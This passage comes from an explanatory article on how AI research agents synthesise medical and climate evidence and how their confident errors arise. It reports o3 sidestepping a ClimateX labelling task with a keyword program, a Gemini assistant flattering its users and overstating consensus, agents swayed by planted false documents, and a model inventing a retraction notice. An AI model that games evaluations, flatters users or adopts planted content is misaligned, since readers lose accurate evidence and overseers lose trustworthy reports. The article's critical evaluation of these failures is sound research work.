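Agents scored much lower when the review was hidden. Gumus ran 40 of the questions in a clean room that blocked all Cochrane reviews and cut off the search at the reviewers' own search date. Mean scores on these questions fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57. In 43 of the 160 runs, the agent kept searching until it reached its limit and never answered. Doubling the limit raised two agents' scores by about 0.29 on the affected questions, so the clean-room scores partly measure whether an agent stops searching in time to answer.

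In a sample of 17 failed clean-room answers, 10 expressed less certainty than the review and only 2 overclaimed. The cautious answers accurately reported the limited evidence the agents could see. The reviewers had read full papers and pooled the results, and an agent with a few abstracts had no good reason to be as confident. Marking such an answer as a failure is fair as a measure of agreement with the review, but it penalises the agent for matching its certainty to its evidence, which a reader would want it to do.

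Passing answers were often the less cautious ones. Of 11 passing clean-room answers in the sample, 7 overclaimed. One called the evidence high-certainty and said a treatment made little or no difference, although the review had found the effect very uncertain. It passed because it later mentioned low to very low certainty. AI models coded the answers, and the sample deliberately included many low scores, so these counts don't show how common each error is.

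EvidenceAgentBench is also a first version. Gumus drafted the scoring rules from the reviews' abstracts, and physicians had not yet graded any answers. Stronger models than the ones tested were available, and they may search more efficiently.

### How good is the yardstick?

All these scores measure agreement with a published review, so they are only as reliable as the review and the comparison with it.

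Experts don't always agree on whether a model's conclusion matches a review's. When two doctors labelled 129 facts from SciConBench as supported, contradicted or not supported, they gave the same label 69% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52, usually considered moderate. They agreed more often, 83% of the time, on whether an agent's conclusion contained a given fact from the review. In one case, an agent wrote that higher doses of therapy generally improve movement in the later phases after a stroke. One doctor thought this covered the review's statement that additional rehabilitation may bring added benefits, and the other did not. When GPT-5.4 mini did the grading, it agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

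The label "not supported" causes a larger problem because it can apply to true facts. A true fact counts against an agent if the review's abstract and summary leave it out, even if it appears in the full review or in a better trial published later. In the clean room, 49% of the facts from o3-deep-research were unsupported, 45% were supported and 6% were contradicted. Excluding the unsupported facts, 88% agreed with the review, compared with 95% for OpenEvidence. These percentages overstate how well the agents match the reviews, since they don't account for omissions and include easy statements such as calls for more research. But they show that low precision in SciConBench comes mostly from unsupported facts, whose accuracy is unknown, and much less from contradicted ones.

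The review can also be wrong or incomplete. As described earlier, published reviews often contain extraction errors, and otto-SR found eligible studies that Cochrane reviews had not included. An agent that found such studies and reached a better conclusion would lose points for disagreeing with the review.

Reviews also go out of date. Jung and colleagues cite research finding that only a small portion of updated Cochrane reviews changed their conclusions. The rate was higher in EvidenceAgentBench, where 34 questions had an earlier version of the review. The conclusion on the main outcome had changed in 11, stayed the same in 18 and could not be compared in 5. The sample is small, and teams may be more likely to update a review when they expect new evidence to matter.

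Outdated reviews can cause errors in an agent's conclusions as well as in benchmarks. In one run, an agent read a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its database record as replaced by newer reviews. The agent didn't look for them and reported that the evidence was of low certainty, while the current review found high-certainty evidence that the treatment made no difference.

A review's age matters less in MedEvidence because the models receive the same studies as the reviewers did. It also matters less in SciConBench and EvidenceAgentBench, which mainly use recent reviews.

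None of the four tests measured how well an independent team of experts would do. Jung and colleagues did not try, because a single Cochrane review can take more than two years. The five meta-analyses of statins from the first section suggest that human agreement can be low. Their teams split three to two, so two teams picked at random would agree only 40% of the time. That example was chosen because the teams disagreed, so agreement is surely higher on most questions. Until someone measures how often expert teams agree, a score of 62% can't show how far models fall short of experts.

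## How do models handle disagreement in climate science?

Medical reviewers mostly combine trials, but climate scientists have only one Earth, so they can't run a randomised trial on it. They rely on measurements, traces of past climates, physical theory and climate models, which are programs that simulate the atmosphere and oceans. These models represent processes such as cloud formation differently, so research groups run many of them on the same experiments and compare the results.

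The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate science for governments. Its authors rate their confidence in many findings, from "very low" to "very high". The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a committee wrote for two workshops and the panel has not endorsed, explains that the authors base these ratings on the quality of the evidence and how well the literature agrees. They express probability on a separate scale, where "likely" means a chance of more than 66%.

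The confidence term combines evidence and agreement, so a reader who sees only "medium confidence" can't tell whether there are few studies or many that conflict.

Climate science also has fewer systematic reviews than medicine to check a language model against. According to the IPCC background material, researchers still synthesize empirical climate research mainly through traditional literature reviews, which often lack an explicit protocol. Tests of language models are fewer and weaker in climate science than in medicine.

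### The example of climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. Carbon Brief's *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (2020), by scientists who assessed the evidence, recounts how estimates have changed. In 1979 Jule Charney suggested a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, based largely on two climate models that gave 2°C and 4°C. The IPCC put the likely range at 2.0°C to 4.5°C in 2007 but returned to Charney's range in 2013. By then, estimates from the temperature record centred on about 2°C, while climate models and studies of the underlying processes pointed to higher values.

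Part of the explanation is that the temperature record is a poor guide to long-term warming. Aerosols, which are particles from air pollution and volcanoes, cool the planet by an uncertain amount. If they have offset a lot of warming, the true climate sensitivity is higher than the record suggests. Feedbacks, which amplify or dampen warming, may also have worked differently in recent decades than they will later.

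In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) worked out which values of climate sensitivity each line of evidence could rule out.

| Evidence | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback processes | Below 2°C, clouds would have to dampen warming, which is very unlikely | Above 4.5°C, clouds would have to amplify warming much more than satellite data suggest |
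| Temperature record | About 1°C of warming before carbon dioxide has doubled makes values below 2°C very unlikely | Sets almost no upper limit, because the effect of aerosols is uncertain |
| Past climates | Below 1.5°C, scientists must have overestimated the warmth of a period three million years ago | The limited cooling of the last ice age is the best single evidence against high values |

They then used Bayesian statistics to combine the evidence, multiplying together how well each line of evidence fits a possible value. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that only three sensitivities are possible and that all are equally probable at the start.

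| Fit with the evidence | 1.5°C | 3°C | 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature record | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Past climates | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Feedback processes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.02 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Resulting probability | 2% | 91% | 7% |

The temperature record alone would give 3°C a probability of only 43%. Together, the three lines of evidence raise it to 91%, even though none is decisive. Combining them by multiplication assumes that their errors are independent.

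The real assessment found a likely range of 2.6°C to 4.1°C, with a best estimate slightly above 3°C. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a similar likely range, 2.5°C to 4°C.

### Why a sentence-level detector would misread this evidence

Suppose one abstract reports that the temperature record implies a climate sensitivity of about 2°C, and another that cloud processes imply about 4°C. An NLI classifier would probably label the pair a contradiction, since the sensitivity can't be both. But each estimate has a wide range, and the ranges may overlap, as they did in 2013. The first study may also describe only how feedbacks worked in recent decades.

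Small differences in definition cause similar mistakes. Sherwood and colleagues give a range of 2.6°C to 4.1°C for equilibrium sensitivity and 2.6°C to 3.9°C for "effective" sensitivity, which scientists typically extrapolate from the first 150 years after CO2 doubles. A detector that dropped the word "effective" could flag these two ranges as a contradiction. It could also flag a conflict between the IPCC's 2007 and 2013 ranges if it ignored the dates.

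Dismissing the disagreement would also be a mistake. The scientists writing for Carbon Brief call the gap in 2013 "worrying" even though the ranges overlapped, and researchers spent years working out why the estimates differed. A good summary from that time would have reported both the overlap and the unexplained gap. A detector that only labels pairs of sentences can't report both or combine the evidence into a narrower range.

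### Claims with evidence on both sides

CLIMATE-FEVER, an older test set, does have a label for mixed evidence. It contains 1,535 real claims about climate change collected from the internet (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian, *CLIMATE-FEVER*, 2020), each paired with five sentences from Wikipedia. Up to five people labelled each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information (*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, 2024). A claim with both supporting and refuting sentences is labelled "disputed".

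Under this rule, one refuting sentence makes a claim disputed even if the other four support it. If annotators mistook 3% of supporting sentences for refuting ones, about 14% of claims with five supporting sentences would be wrongly labelled disputed. The label is also based on a handful of Wikipedia sentences, which may conflict even when climate scientists agree.

Researchers often drop the disputed label. *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) kept only claims with a clear majority of evidence for or against them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses all 1,535 claims but labels 375 as supported, 164 as refuted and 996 as lacking enough information. The paper also wrongly describes the claims as coming from scientific literature. An overall score on either version can't show how well a model handles mixed evidence. No one seems to have published results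 for 2025 or 2026 models on the disputed claims.

### Do models know how confident the IPCC is?

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, tested whether language models could predict the IPCC's confidence terms. They collected 8,094 sentences from its latest assessment, removed the term from each, and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. On a test set of 300 sentences, GPT-4 chose correctly up to 47% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

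The same researchers tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025).

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Small classifier trained on other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| o3 | 40.7% |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% |

Without search, models show little sign of progress since 2023. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is 43% to 54%, which includes GPT-4's earlier score. Most models also overestimated the IPCC's confidence, especially for low- and medium-confidence statements, where readers most need to know that the evidence is thin or conflicting.

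Some of the correct answers required no knowledge of climate science. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 sentences directly and eventually wrote a short program that assigned labels based on certain words, such as "high" for sentences with "very likely" and "medium" for those with "suggest". This program produced o3's score of 40.7%, which was higher than the three people's.

Models may also do better on text that was in their training data. In the 2023 test, they distinguished the confidence levels about twice as well for the IPCC report on physical science, published before GPT-3.5's training data ended, as for the two later reports. But the later reports also covered different subjects, so this doesn't prove that training data explains the difference.

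Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently makes models worse at judging confidence, but their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are less consistent. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, rose to 45.0% with a little, fell to 35.7% with more, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With only 300 sentences, chance could explain some of these changes. The evidence that reasoning increased overconfidence is somewhat better, since average overconfidence rose from 6% without reasoning to 21% with a moderate amount.

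The researchers take the high score with search as evidence that models mainly lack access to the right information. However, the IPCC's reports are free online, and the paper doesn't mention filtering them out, so Gemini may have found the original sentence with its confidence term. As with Cochrane reviews, only a clean-room evaluation could show whether a model can reach the experts' rating from the underlying studies. No one seems to have run one for climate science, or to have published ClimateX results for 2026 models.

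### Debating models and maps of the literature

*Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Climinator, which checks claims through a debate between language models. Some models act as advocates and draw on different sources, such as IPCC reports and research papers. Another mediates by comparing their positions and working towards a verdict. The developers report "remarkable accuracy" on claims from two fact-checking websites, Climate Feedback and Skeptical Science. When they added an advocate for climate science denial, the debate still reliably reached the scientific consensus.

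Checking claims from Climate Feedback is useful for correcting misinformation but is a weak test of how well a model handles scientific disagreement. *Automatic Claim Review* notes that the vast majority of claims on the site are incorrect or partly incorrect, so a program that rejected every one would also score well. A system that always settled on one answer would hide the disagreement on an open question, such as climate sensitivity in 2013. Climinator's published results predate the 2025 and 2026 models.

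Machine-learning maps of the climate literature have the more modest aim of showing where research is plentiful or scarce. To make one, people label thousands of papers by topic, and a classifier learns from these examples to sort a much larger collection. According to the IPCC background material, such classifiers could filter more than 50,000 records for relevance, but they may favour research from richer countries if the training examples are unbalanced.

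Maps catalogue studies but don't necessarily combine their findings. A map can help with the first step of a synthesis, which is finding the studies. If it shows 40 studies of heat and crop yields in one region, though, a reader still has to check whether they contradict each other.

### Experts revise a report drafted by Gemini

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study that seems to be the closest climate equivalent to the tests against medical reviews. In late 2025, 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to write a report on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. Measurements, traces of past climates and climate models give conflicting evidence about the circulation's stability.

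Gemini drafted the outline and sections, and the scientists revised them through 104 versions. They spent about 46 hours in total and estimated that similar work would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

In two especially important corrections, the experts contradicted the draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, and lowered the confidence in the finding that humans had caused the weakening from medium to low. They also added evidence the draft had missed, including ocean measurements suggesting that the circulation had been more stable than previously thought. Buck and colleagues observe that the assistant seemed to smooth over conflicts to tell a unified story.

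The headline figures make these errors easy to overlook. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 had a counterpart in the final report, a "retention" of 93.9%. But a sentence counted as retained if its theme survived, even if the experts changed what it said, so retention doesn't measure accuracy. For example, the draft recommended refining the theory behind certain statistical warning signs of a collapse, while the final report recommended moving beyond purely statistical signs, and the researchers list this pair as a match. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 58.3% had no counterpart in the draft.

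The study covered one topic and had no comparison group working without AI. The 13 scientists also co-wrote the paper with Google DeepMind staff. In a survey afterwards, 62% of the scientists said they had noticed the assistant being too agreeable, and none fully trusted it. About a third thought its draft had anchored their thinking. Experts who start from a one-sided draft may overlook the evidence missing from it.

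Al Kalbani and colleagues compared model-written syntheses with a complete manual review of research on the Spanish plume, which is a weather pattern rather than a climate topic. Two experts rated each of three syntheses on ten themes, using criteria such as accuracy and insight. Four of the themes came from concerns raised in the manual review, so the models had some guidance on what to look for, and even high ratings would not show that they could find those concerns unaided.

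### AI in the next IPCC assessment

The growth of the climate literature gives the IPCC a strong reason to consider AI for its seventh assessment. According to estimates in its background material, the literature doubles every five to six years, and each year now brings about as many new studies as the first four assessments covered in total. AI agents could, according to the same document, map contradictory claims across a set of papers and link each claim to its source, but errors can build up over several steps.

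The document also states that AI cannot assign confidence ratings or resolve genuine scientific disagreement, and that gradual improvements will not change this. The available tests don't support a conclusion that strong. They show that models from 2023 to 2025 judged confidence poorly, and ClimateX gave the models isolated sentences without the evidence behind them. A better reason to leave the ratings to people is that IPCC authors are accountable for their text.

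Al Khourdajie's *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (2025) distinguishes "addressable" limitations of language models from "inherent" ones, and describes how machine learning could help at each stage of an assessment. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) presents four scenarios, including one in which people come to see AI as more reliable than experts and another in which the public turns against it.

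For now, the IPCC's rules on AI are cautious. For its special report on climate change and cities, the first report of the current cycle, authors may use AI for tasks such as searching and translation if they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and support staff check the submitted material.

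These rules may change, because the report's leaders plan to adopt, where possible, recommendations from the February 2026 workshop on assessment methods. In December 2026, countries agreed on a 2027 budget but again postponed a decision on when the main reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

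## How do confident errors arise in AI research summaries?

Gemini's draft report on the Atlantic circulation claimed "full scientific consensus" on a question where the evidence conflicts. The agent may never have opened the studies with contrary findings, or it may have read them and left them out. The sentence would look the same either way. Several 2026 experiments separate these causes by changing one part of the process and keeping the rest fixed.

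### The agent reads a selective sample

A deep research agent opens only a few of the documents it could read, and what it finds early affects what it looks for next. If the first study favours a drug, the agent may search for more about the drug's benefits and stop before it reaches a trial that found harm. Its report can then omit that trial even if every citation is accurate.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed in advance the pool of documents that an agent could open. Each document had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The researchers compared the average score of the documents the agent opened with the average for the whole pool.

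They also built an estimator, CESS, that tries to recover the pool average from the few documents the agent read. It resembles a pollster's correction for a sample with too many voters of one kind. Suppose the pool holds ten studies and the agent opens two:

1. Before the search, a program predicts the score of every study from information available in advance. The average prediction is 0.1.
2. The first study the agent opens scores 0.8, and the prediction was 0.4. The second scores 0.6, and the prediction was 0.2. Both predictions were therefore 0.4 too low.
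3. The program weights each error by how likely the agent was to pick that study. A random pick would give each study a 10% chance. The first had a 40% chance, so its error counts for a quarter, or 0.1. The second had a 20% chance, so its error counts for half, or 0.2.
4. The average of the two weighted errors, 0.15, is added to the average prediction. This gives 0.25, while the two opened studies alone average 0.7.
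5. A correction based on two studies is unstable, so the program moves the result part of the way back towards the prediction. Going halfway gives about 0.18.

If the agent can stop early, CESS also gives extra weight to documents from later rounds, which many searches never reach. The method requires a full list of the pool and a record of the agent's probabilities, which users of commercial products don't normally have.

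The largest errors came from a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 questions from a collection of claims for debate. After the agent had read two documents, their average differed from the pool average by 0.57. In 49% of runs, the average of the documents read was in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative).

Much of this error probably comes from reading only two documents. If half the pool scored 1 and half −1, two documents picked at random would miss the pool's mean by 0.5 on average. The researchers measured selection better by changing only the order of the documents. Listing the supporting ones first instead of the opposing ones moved the average score of the opened documents by 0.58. By the fourth search, the agent was writing different queries in 64% of the paired runs.

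The bias was smaller on 200 medical questions from systematic reviews, where two small models opened four documents from pools of about 16. The error was 0.17, and changing the order moved the average by 0.24. CESS reduced the error only to 0.16, compared with a reduction from 0.57 to 0.23 on the debate questions. However, the advance predictions alone had an error of 0.24 on the debate questions, without the agent reading anything.

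The pool average can also misrepresent a treatment's effect, because it counts every study equally, whatever its size, and scores a medical study with no significant effect near zero. Trial B from the first section would therefore count as showing almost no effect, although its result is compatible with trial A's.

In another 4,800 runs, Xiao and colleagues varied how the agent chose documents and when it stopped. Across three runs of the same question, the effect of letting the agent choose documents was fairly repeatable, with a correlation of about 0.68, but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was hardly repeatable, with a correlation of about 0.10. A user who gets the same answer from three runs may therefore be seeing the result of the same biased selection of documents each time.

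### One plausible document replaces the records

An agent can also find sound evidence and then abandon it for a document that answers the question more directly. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 questions whose answers must be worked out from business records. One question is which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, but two separate chains of records, such as certificate lists and delivery logs, lead to the same company.

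The researchers ran each question twice. The second time, they added one document that stated a wrong answer outright, in this case a short trade review that named a different supplier. The question and the true records stayed the same.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
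| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points for four models. A fifth, Qwen3-32B, lost only 7 points, but it had answered 13% of the questions correctly to begin with.

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in all 100 runs with the false document, so the agents did not fail for lack of true records. But it searched less, an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete chain of records for 16 questions instead of 45. In some runs it gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

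When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records instead of having it search for them, it answered every question correctly without the false document and 91 of 100 with it, so it could reconcile the evidence once it had all of it. The instructions also affected its accuracy. In the run used for these comparisons, GPT-5.4 answered 12 questions correctly with the false document present. A general request to verify evidence raised this to 28, and an instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67. The second instruction describes the specific problem the researchers had planted, though, and a user wouldn't normally know that there was one.

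The fall would probably be smaller in a scientific literature, because reports of sound trials usually state the findings. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a true report that gave the answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. Models also did much better on HealthContradict, where each of the two web pages had a clear position. The nearest scientific case is a one-line statement in a review article that a drug works, when the trial's tables show a benefit in only one group of patients.

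Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in long reports. They gave agents misleading documents and counted how often the agents endorsed the false conclusion in their final reports. An average of 55% of reports endorsed it when agents received one misleading document, compared with none when they received no such document. Adding up to four more barely changed the rate.

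Timing had a much larger effect. Reports adopted the false conclusion 41% of the time when the agent read the misleading material at the start, but 86% of the time when the material appeared just before the agent wrote the report. An agent misled early still has time to find contrary evidence before it writes. The researchers used only documents that five models had recognised as misleading when checking each one separately. The agents could spot a bad source, but often didn't while working on another task.

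### One source counts as several

A single trial can appear in a journal article, a press release, two reviews and a guideline. Systematic reviewers group these reports so that they count the trial only once. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same. Each invented claim had a network of linked evidence, in which a model could reach the same study by several routes, such as a table and a conclusion.

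The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to a claim when all the evidence supported it.

| Model | One study, one route | One study, five routes | Five studies, one route each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

In this test, only Qwen3-4B treated a repeated study as new evidence, raising its estimate almost as much for one study shown five times as for five separate studies. Confidence fell slightly in Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini when the same study was repeated, and Qwen3-1.7B's estimate did not depend on the amount of evidence.

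The results changed when one study supported the claim and another opposed it, making "mixed" the correct verdict. Qwen3-1.7B answered "support" 69 percentage points more often when the supporting study was repeated by five routes. The repetition did not change the verdicts of Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, but it raised the probability they assigned to the claim by about 5 points.

Repetition had a more consistent effect when the models had six moves to explore the network themselves. All four returned more often to studies they had already seen, by 6 to 39 points, though two became less accurate and two more accurate. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 points, apparently because it used up its moves on repeated studies before reaching the opposing one. Each claim had only two studies, and the share that GPT-5-mini found fell by 31 points, which is what would happen if it missed one of the two in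 an extra 62% of runs.

The models here are small, and the claims are invented and identically worded. Real papers from the same trial are worded differently and sometimes have different authors, which would make their shared source harder to recognise.

### Retracted papers stay in use

Journals retract papers when they discover serious errors or misconduct. A retracted study that disagrees with sound ones can make a settled question look controversial, and one that agrees with them makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

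Models that work from memory seldom identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three freely downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models labeled 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted, often giving as the reason that the text didn't mention a retraction. Because the prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, some may have been able to identify more retractions than their answers showed.

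The models rarely made the opposite error, wrongly reporting a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about papers in good standing. But they sometimes invented details to support these reports. One model wrote a full retraction notice that accused a sound paper of plagiarism and named the works it had supposedly copied.

An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025), asked ChatGPT whether claims from retracted or questionable papers were true. ChatGPT answered yes or gave a positive response two-thirds of the time, including for a statement that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade before.

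Web access helps, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled eight of the papers correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, three tools made for scientific use, handled none fully correctly. Most often, the tools cited a retracted paper without warning. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, was fully accurate in 2 of 13 cases.

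Repeating the question can also change the answer. Labenbacher and colleagues got conflicting answers to repeated queries between 3% and 25% of the time, depending on the tool. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports similar inconsistency in a test of 21 chatbots on 132 publications.

A tool can use few retracted papers without recognising that they are retracted. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked AI tools one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have used only one because it didn't find the others.

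Some tools do better on famous cases. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, reports that several search-based tools, including Ai2 Scholar QA and the deep research modes of general chatbots, flagged a well-publicised 2020 retraction. But McIntosh and Agrawal, in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

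People make this mistake too. That paper has 94 citations, and 19 of them came after the retraction.

### Does memory override the text?

A model may have read a famous trial many times in training. If it answers from memory, its summary could contradict the text that the user supplied. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 250 published cancer trials in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each trial had met its main goal, then repeated the question with more and more of the text removed. They also edited the abstracts to reverse the trials' reported results.

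| What the model received | Correct answers, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% to 97% |
| Title only | 79% to 88% |
| DOI only (the paper's identifier) | 63% to 67% |
| Abstract with the result reversed | 96% to 99% |
| Reversed abstract and the original DOI | 95% to 99% |

An answer about a reversed abstract was correct if it followed the edited text. The models' answers nearly always did, even when the DOI pointed to a real trial with the opposite result. Adding the DOI made Gemini wrong on about four more of the 104 trials whose abstracts had been edited to report success, and Claude wrong on about two more.

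The DOI alone also helped the models little. Always answering "yes" would be right 58% of the time, and the 95% intervals for Gemini's and Claude's accuracy include that figure. GPT-5.2 did slightly better, but a DOI can reveal the journal and sometimes the year, and some journals publish more successful trials than others. Titles helped more, partly because some of them state the result.

Memory therefore seems to be a minor cause of error when the text states a result plainly and the question has a one-word answer. It can cause more errors when the evidence needs interpreting, as in the logic puzzle where Claude Opus 5 often chose the answer that fitted familiar biology. A model can also answer from memory when the sources give no answer.

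In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked 100 reports from each of two agents for claims that the retrieved sources didn't support. They found such claims in 25 reports from Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, and in 80 from Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash. Step Deep Research tended to invent data when it lacked the evidence to fill a section that the report's structure called for. Because the agents used different models, the comparison can't show whether the model or the software around it caused the difference.

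### The agent sees the evidence but doesn't use it

Yu and colleagues also counted reports that overlooked conflicting sources or relied too heavily on one source. They found 10 from the first agent, nine of which also contained unsupported claims, and 23 from the second. The number of missed contradictions is uncertain because GPT-5 did the counting and the category also includes overreliance on one source.

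*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) examines how an agent can meet decisive evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers built simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. An agent could raise, lower or block gene activity, observe the effects and then name the fault. Because the researchers knew how each organism worked, they could calculate which experiments would separate the true fault from other plausible ones.

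For 43 of the organisms, a second fault also fitted the first observations, but an available experiment could rule it out. The agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, yet named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. They usually saw the evidence early, with a median of 16 experiments left. One agent tested the gene it most suspected, G008, in three ways. All three results pointed to a different fault, but 14 experiments later the agent still named G008 as the fault.

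To find the step that failed, the researchers took one session for each organism, cut it off just before the diagnosis, and gave the same record to seven models with different amounts of help.

| What the models received | Correct, range over seven models |
|---|---|
| The full record, two candidate faults and what each predicts | 88% to 100% |
| The full record and two candidate faults | 51% to 74% |
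| The full record only | 37% to 77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it, as long as someone had already worked out what each explanation predicted. Most of the drop in performance came when the models had to work out the predictions themselves.

Research synthesis often requires the same step. Either the higher dose or a flaw in trial C might explain why trials A and C from the first section disagree. Suppose a fourth, well-run trial gives 40 mg and finds fewer strokes than with placebo. The dose explanation predicts more strokes, so this result counts against it. A model that doesn't derive that prediction can cite the fourth trial correctly and still repeat that the higher dose causes strokes.

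The models also rarely answered "undetermined". When the researchers showed them a single result that fitted both explanations equally well, they gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise chose one explanation. When they had the full record and two candidate explanations, they gave it once in 301 answers. "Undetermined" would have been wrong in that second test, since the record contained decisive evidence, but it would have been less misleading than many of the wrong diagnoses.

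The organisms are far simpler than real ones, and Gogleva and colleagues don't claim that the same failure rates apply to real biology. An advantage of the invented names is that the models couldn't rely on memorized facts.

### What does a stated confidence measure?

Asking a model how sure it is can help readers catch these errors if its stated confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims it calls 90% likely are true. If only 40% of those claims are true, the model is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

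The tests described so far give little reason to rely on such figures. In Han and colleagues' tests, for example, a model's confidence was least reliable after it had read a wrong page, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

In GraphEcho, Qwen3-1.7B rated a claim 90% likely whether it had one study or five, so its stated probability barely reflected the amount of evidence. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on 24% of the claims when the same study appeared by five routes instead of one, although the extra routes added no evidence. Wang and colleagues caution that these stated probabilities did not test calibration, because the claims were fictional and the right answer depended only on the balance of studies.

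Even a good model can't account for evidence it hasn't found. When an agent has found one supporting and one opposing study in a GraphEcho network, the correct answer is "mixed" if those are the only studies, but "support" if there are four more supporting studies, as there are in some networks. If the agent bases its confidence only on the two studies it has found, it will be equally confident in both cases. A useful statement of confidence would also have to include how thorough the search was.

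### From "may help some patients" to "is effective"

These errors can build on each other. Suppose that trials A and B of the invented stroke drug gave 10 mg a day and trial C gave 40 mg, and that the higher dose explains why C found more strokes. The table shows how one sentence of a summary changes over three successive mistakes.

| What happens | The sentence becomes |
|---|---|
| A careful reviewer reads all three trials | At 10 mg a day, the drug may help some patients avoid a stroke, but 40 mg may cause strokes. |
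| The search misses trial C | At 10 mg a day, the drug may help some patients avoid a stroke. |
| The model drops the dose when it extracts the claim | The drug may help some patients avoid a stroke. |
| The model strengthens the verb when it writes the summary | The drug is effective at preventing strokes. |

Each version is grammatical, easy to read, and shorter than the one before. The second sentence doesn't refer to the missing trial, so readers have no sign that it was left out. Dropping the dose makes the sentence simpler, and a reader who has never seen the dose has no reason to ask for it. "Is effective" sounds like ordinary scientific prose, and many abstracts use it correctly.

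The citations don't reveal the error either. The summary can cite two real trials, A and B. Their combined risk ratio of 0.81 favours the drug, so a reader who follows the links will find evidence that it works. To discover the error, the reader would have to notice that both trials used 10 mg and then search for trials of other doses.

A model can make a confident error without inventing anything. The mistakes that lead to one are each common in the tests of screening, extraction and summarising described earlier.

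Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients would have a stroke on placebo. The trials imply about 40 strokes at 10 mg and 65 at 40 mg. A doctor who reads only that the drug is effective and prescribes 40 mg would cause about 15 extra strokes for every 1,000 patients.

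## How are synthesis errors caught, and what do the checks miss?

A doctor who reads that the stroke drug is effective can follow the citations, repeat the question, ask a second model or have a colleague check the answer. These checks catch different errors.

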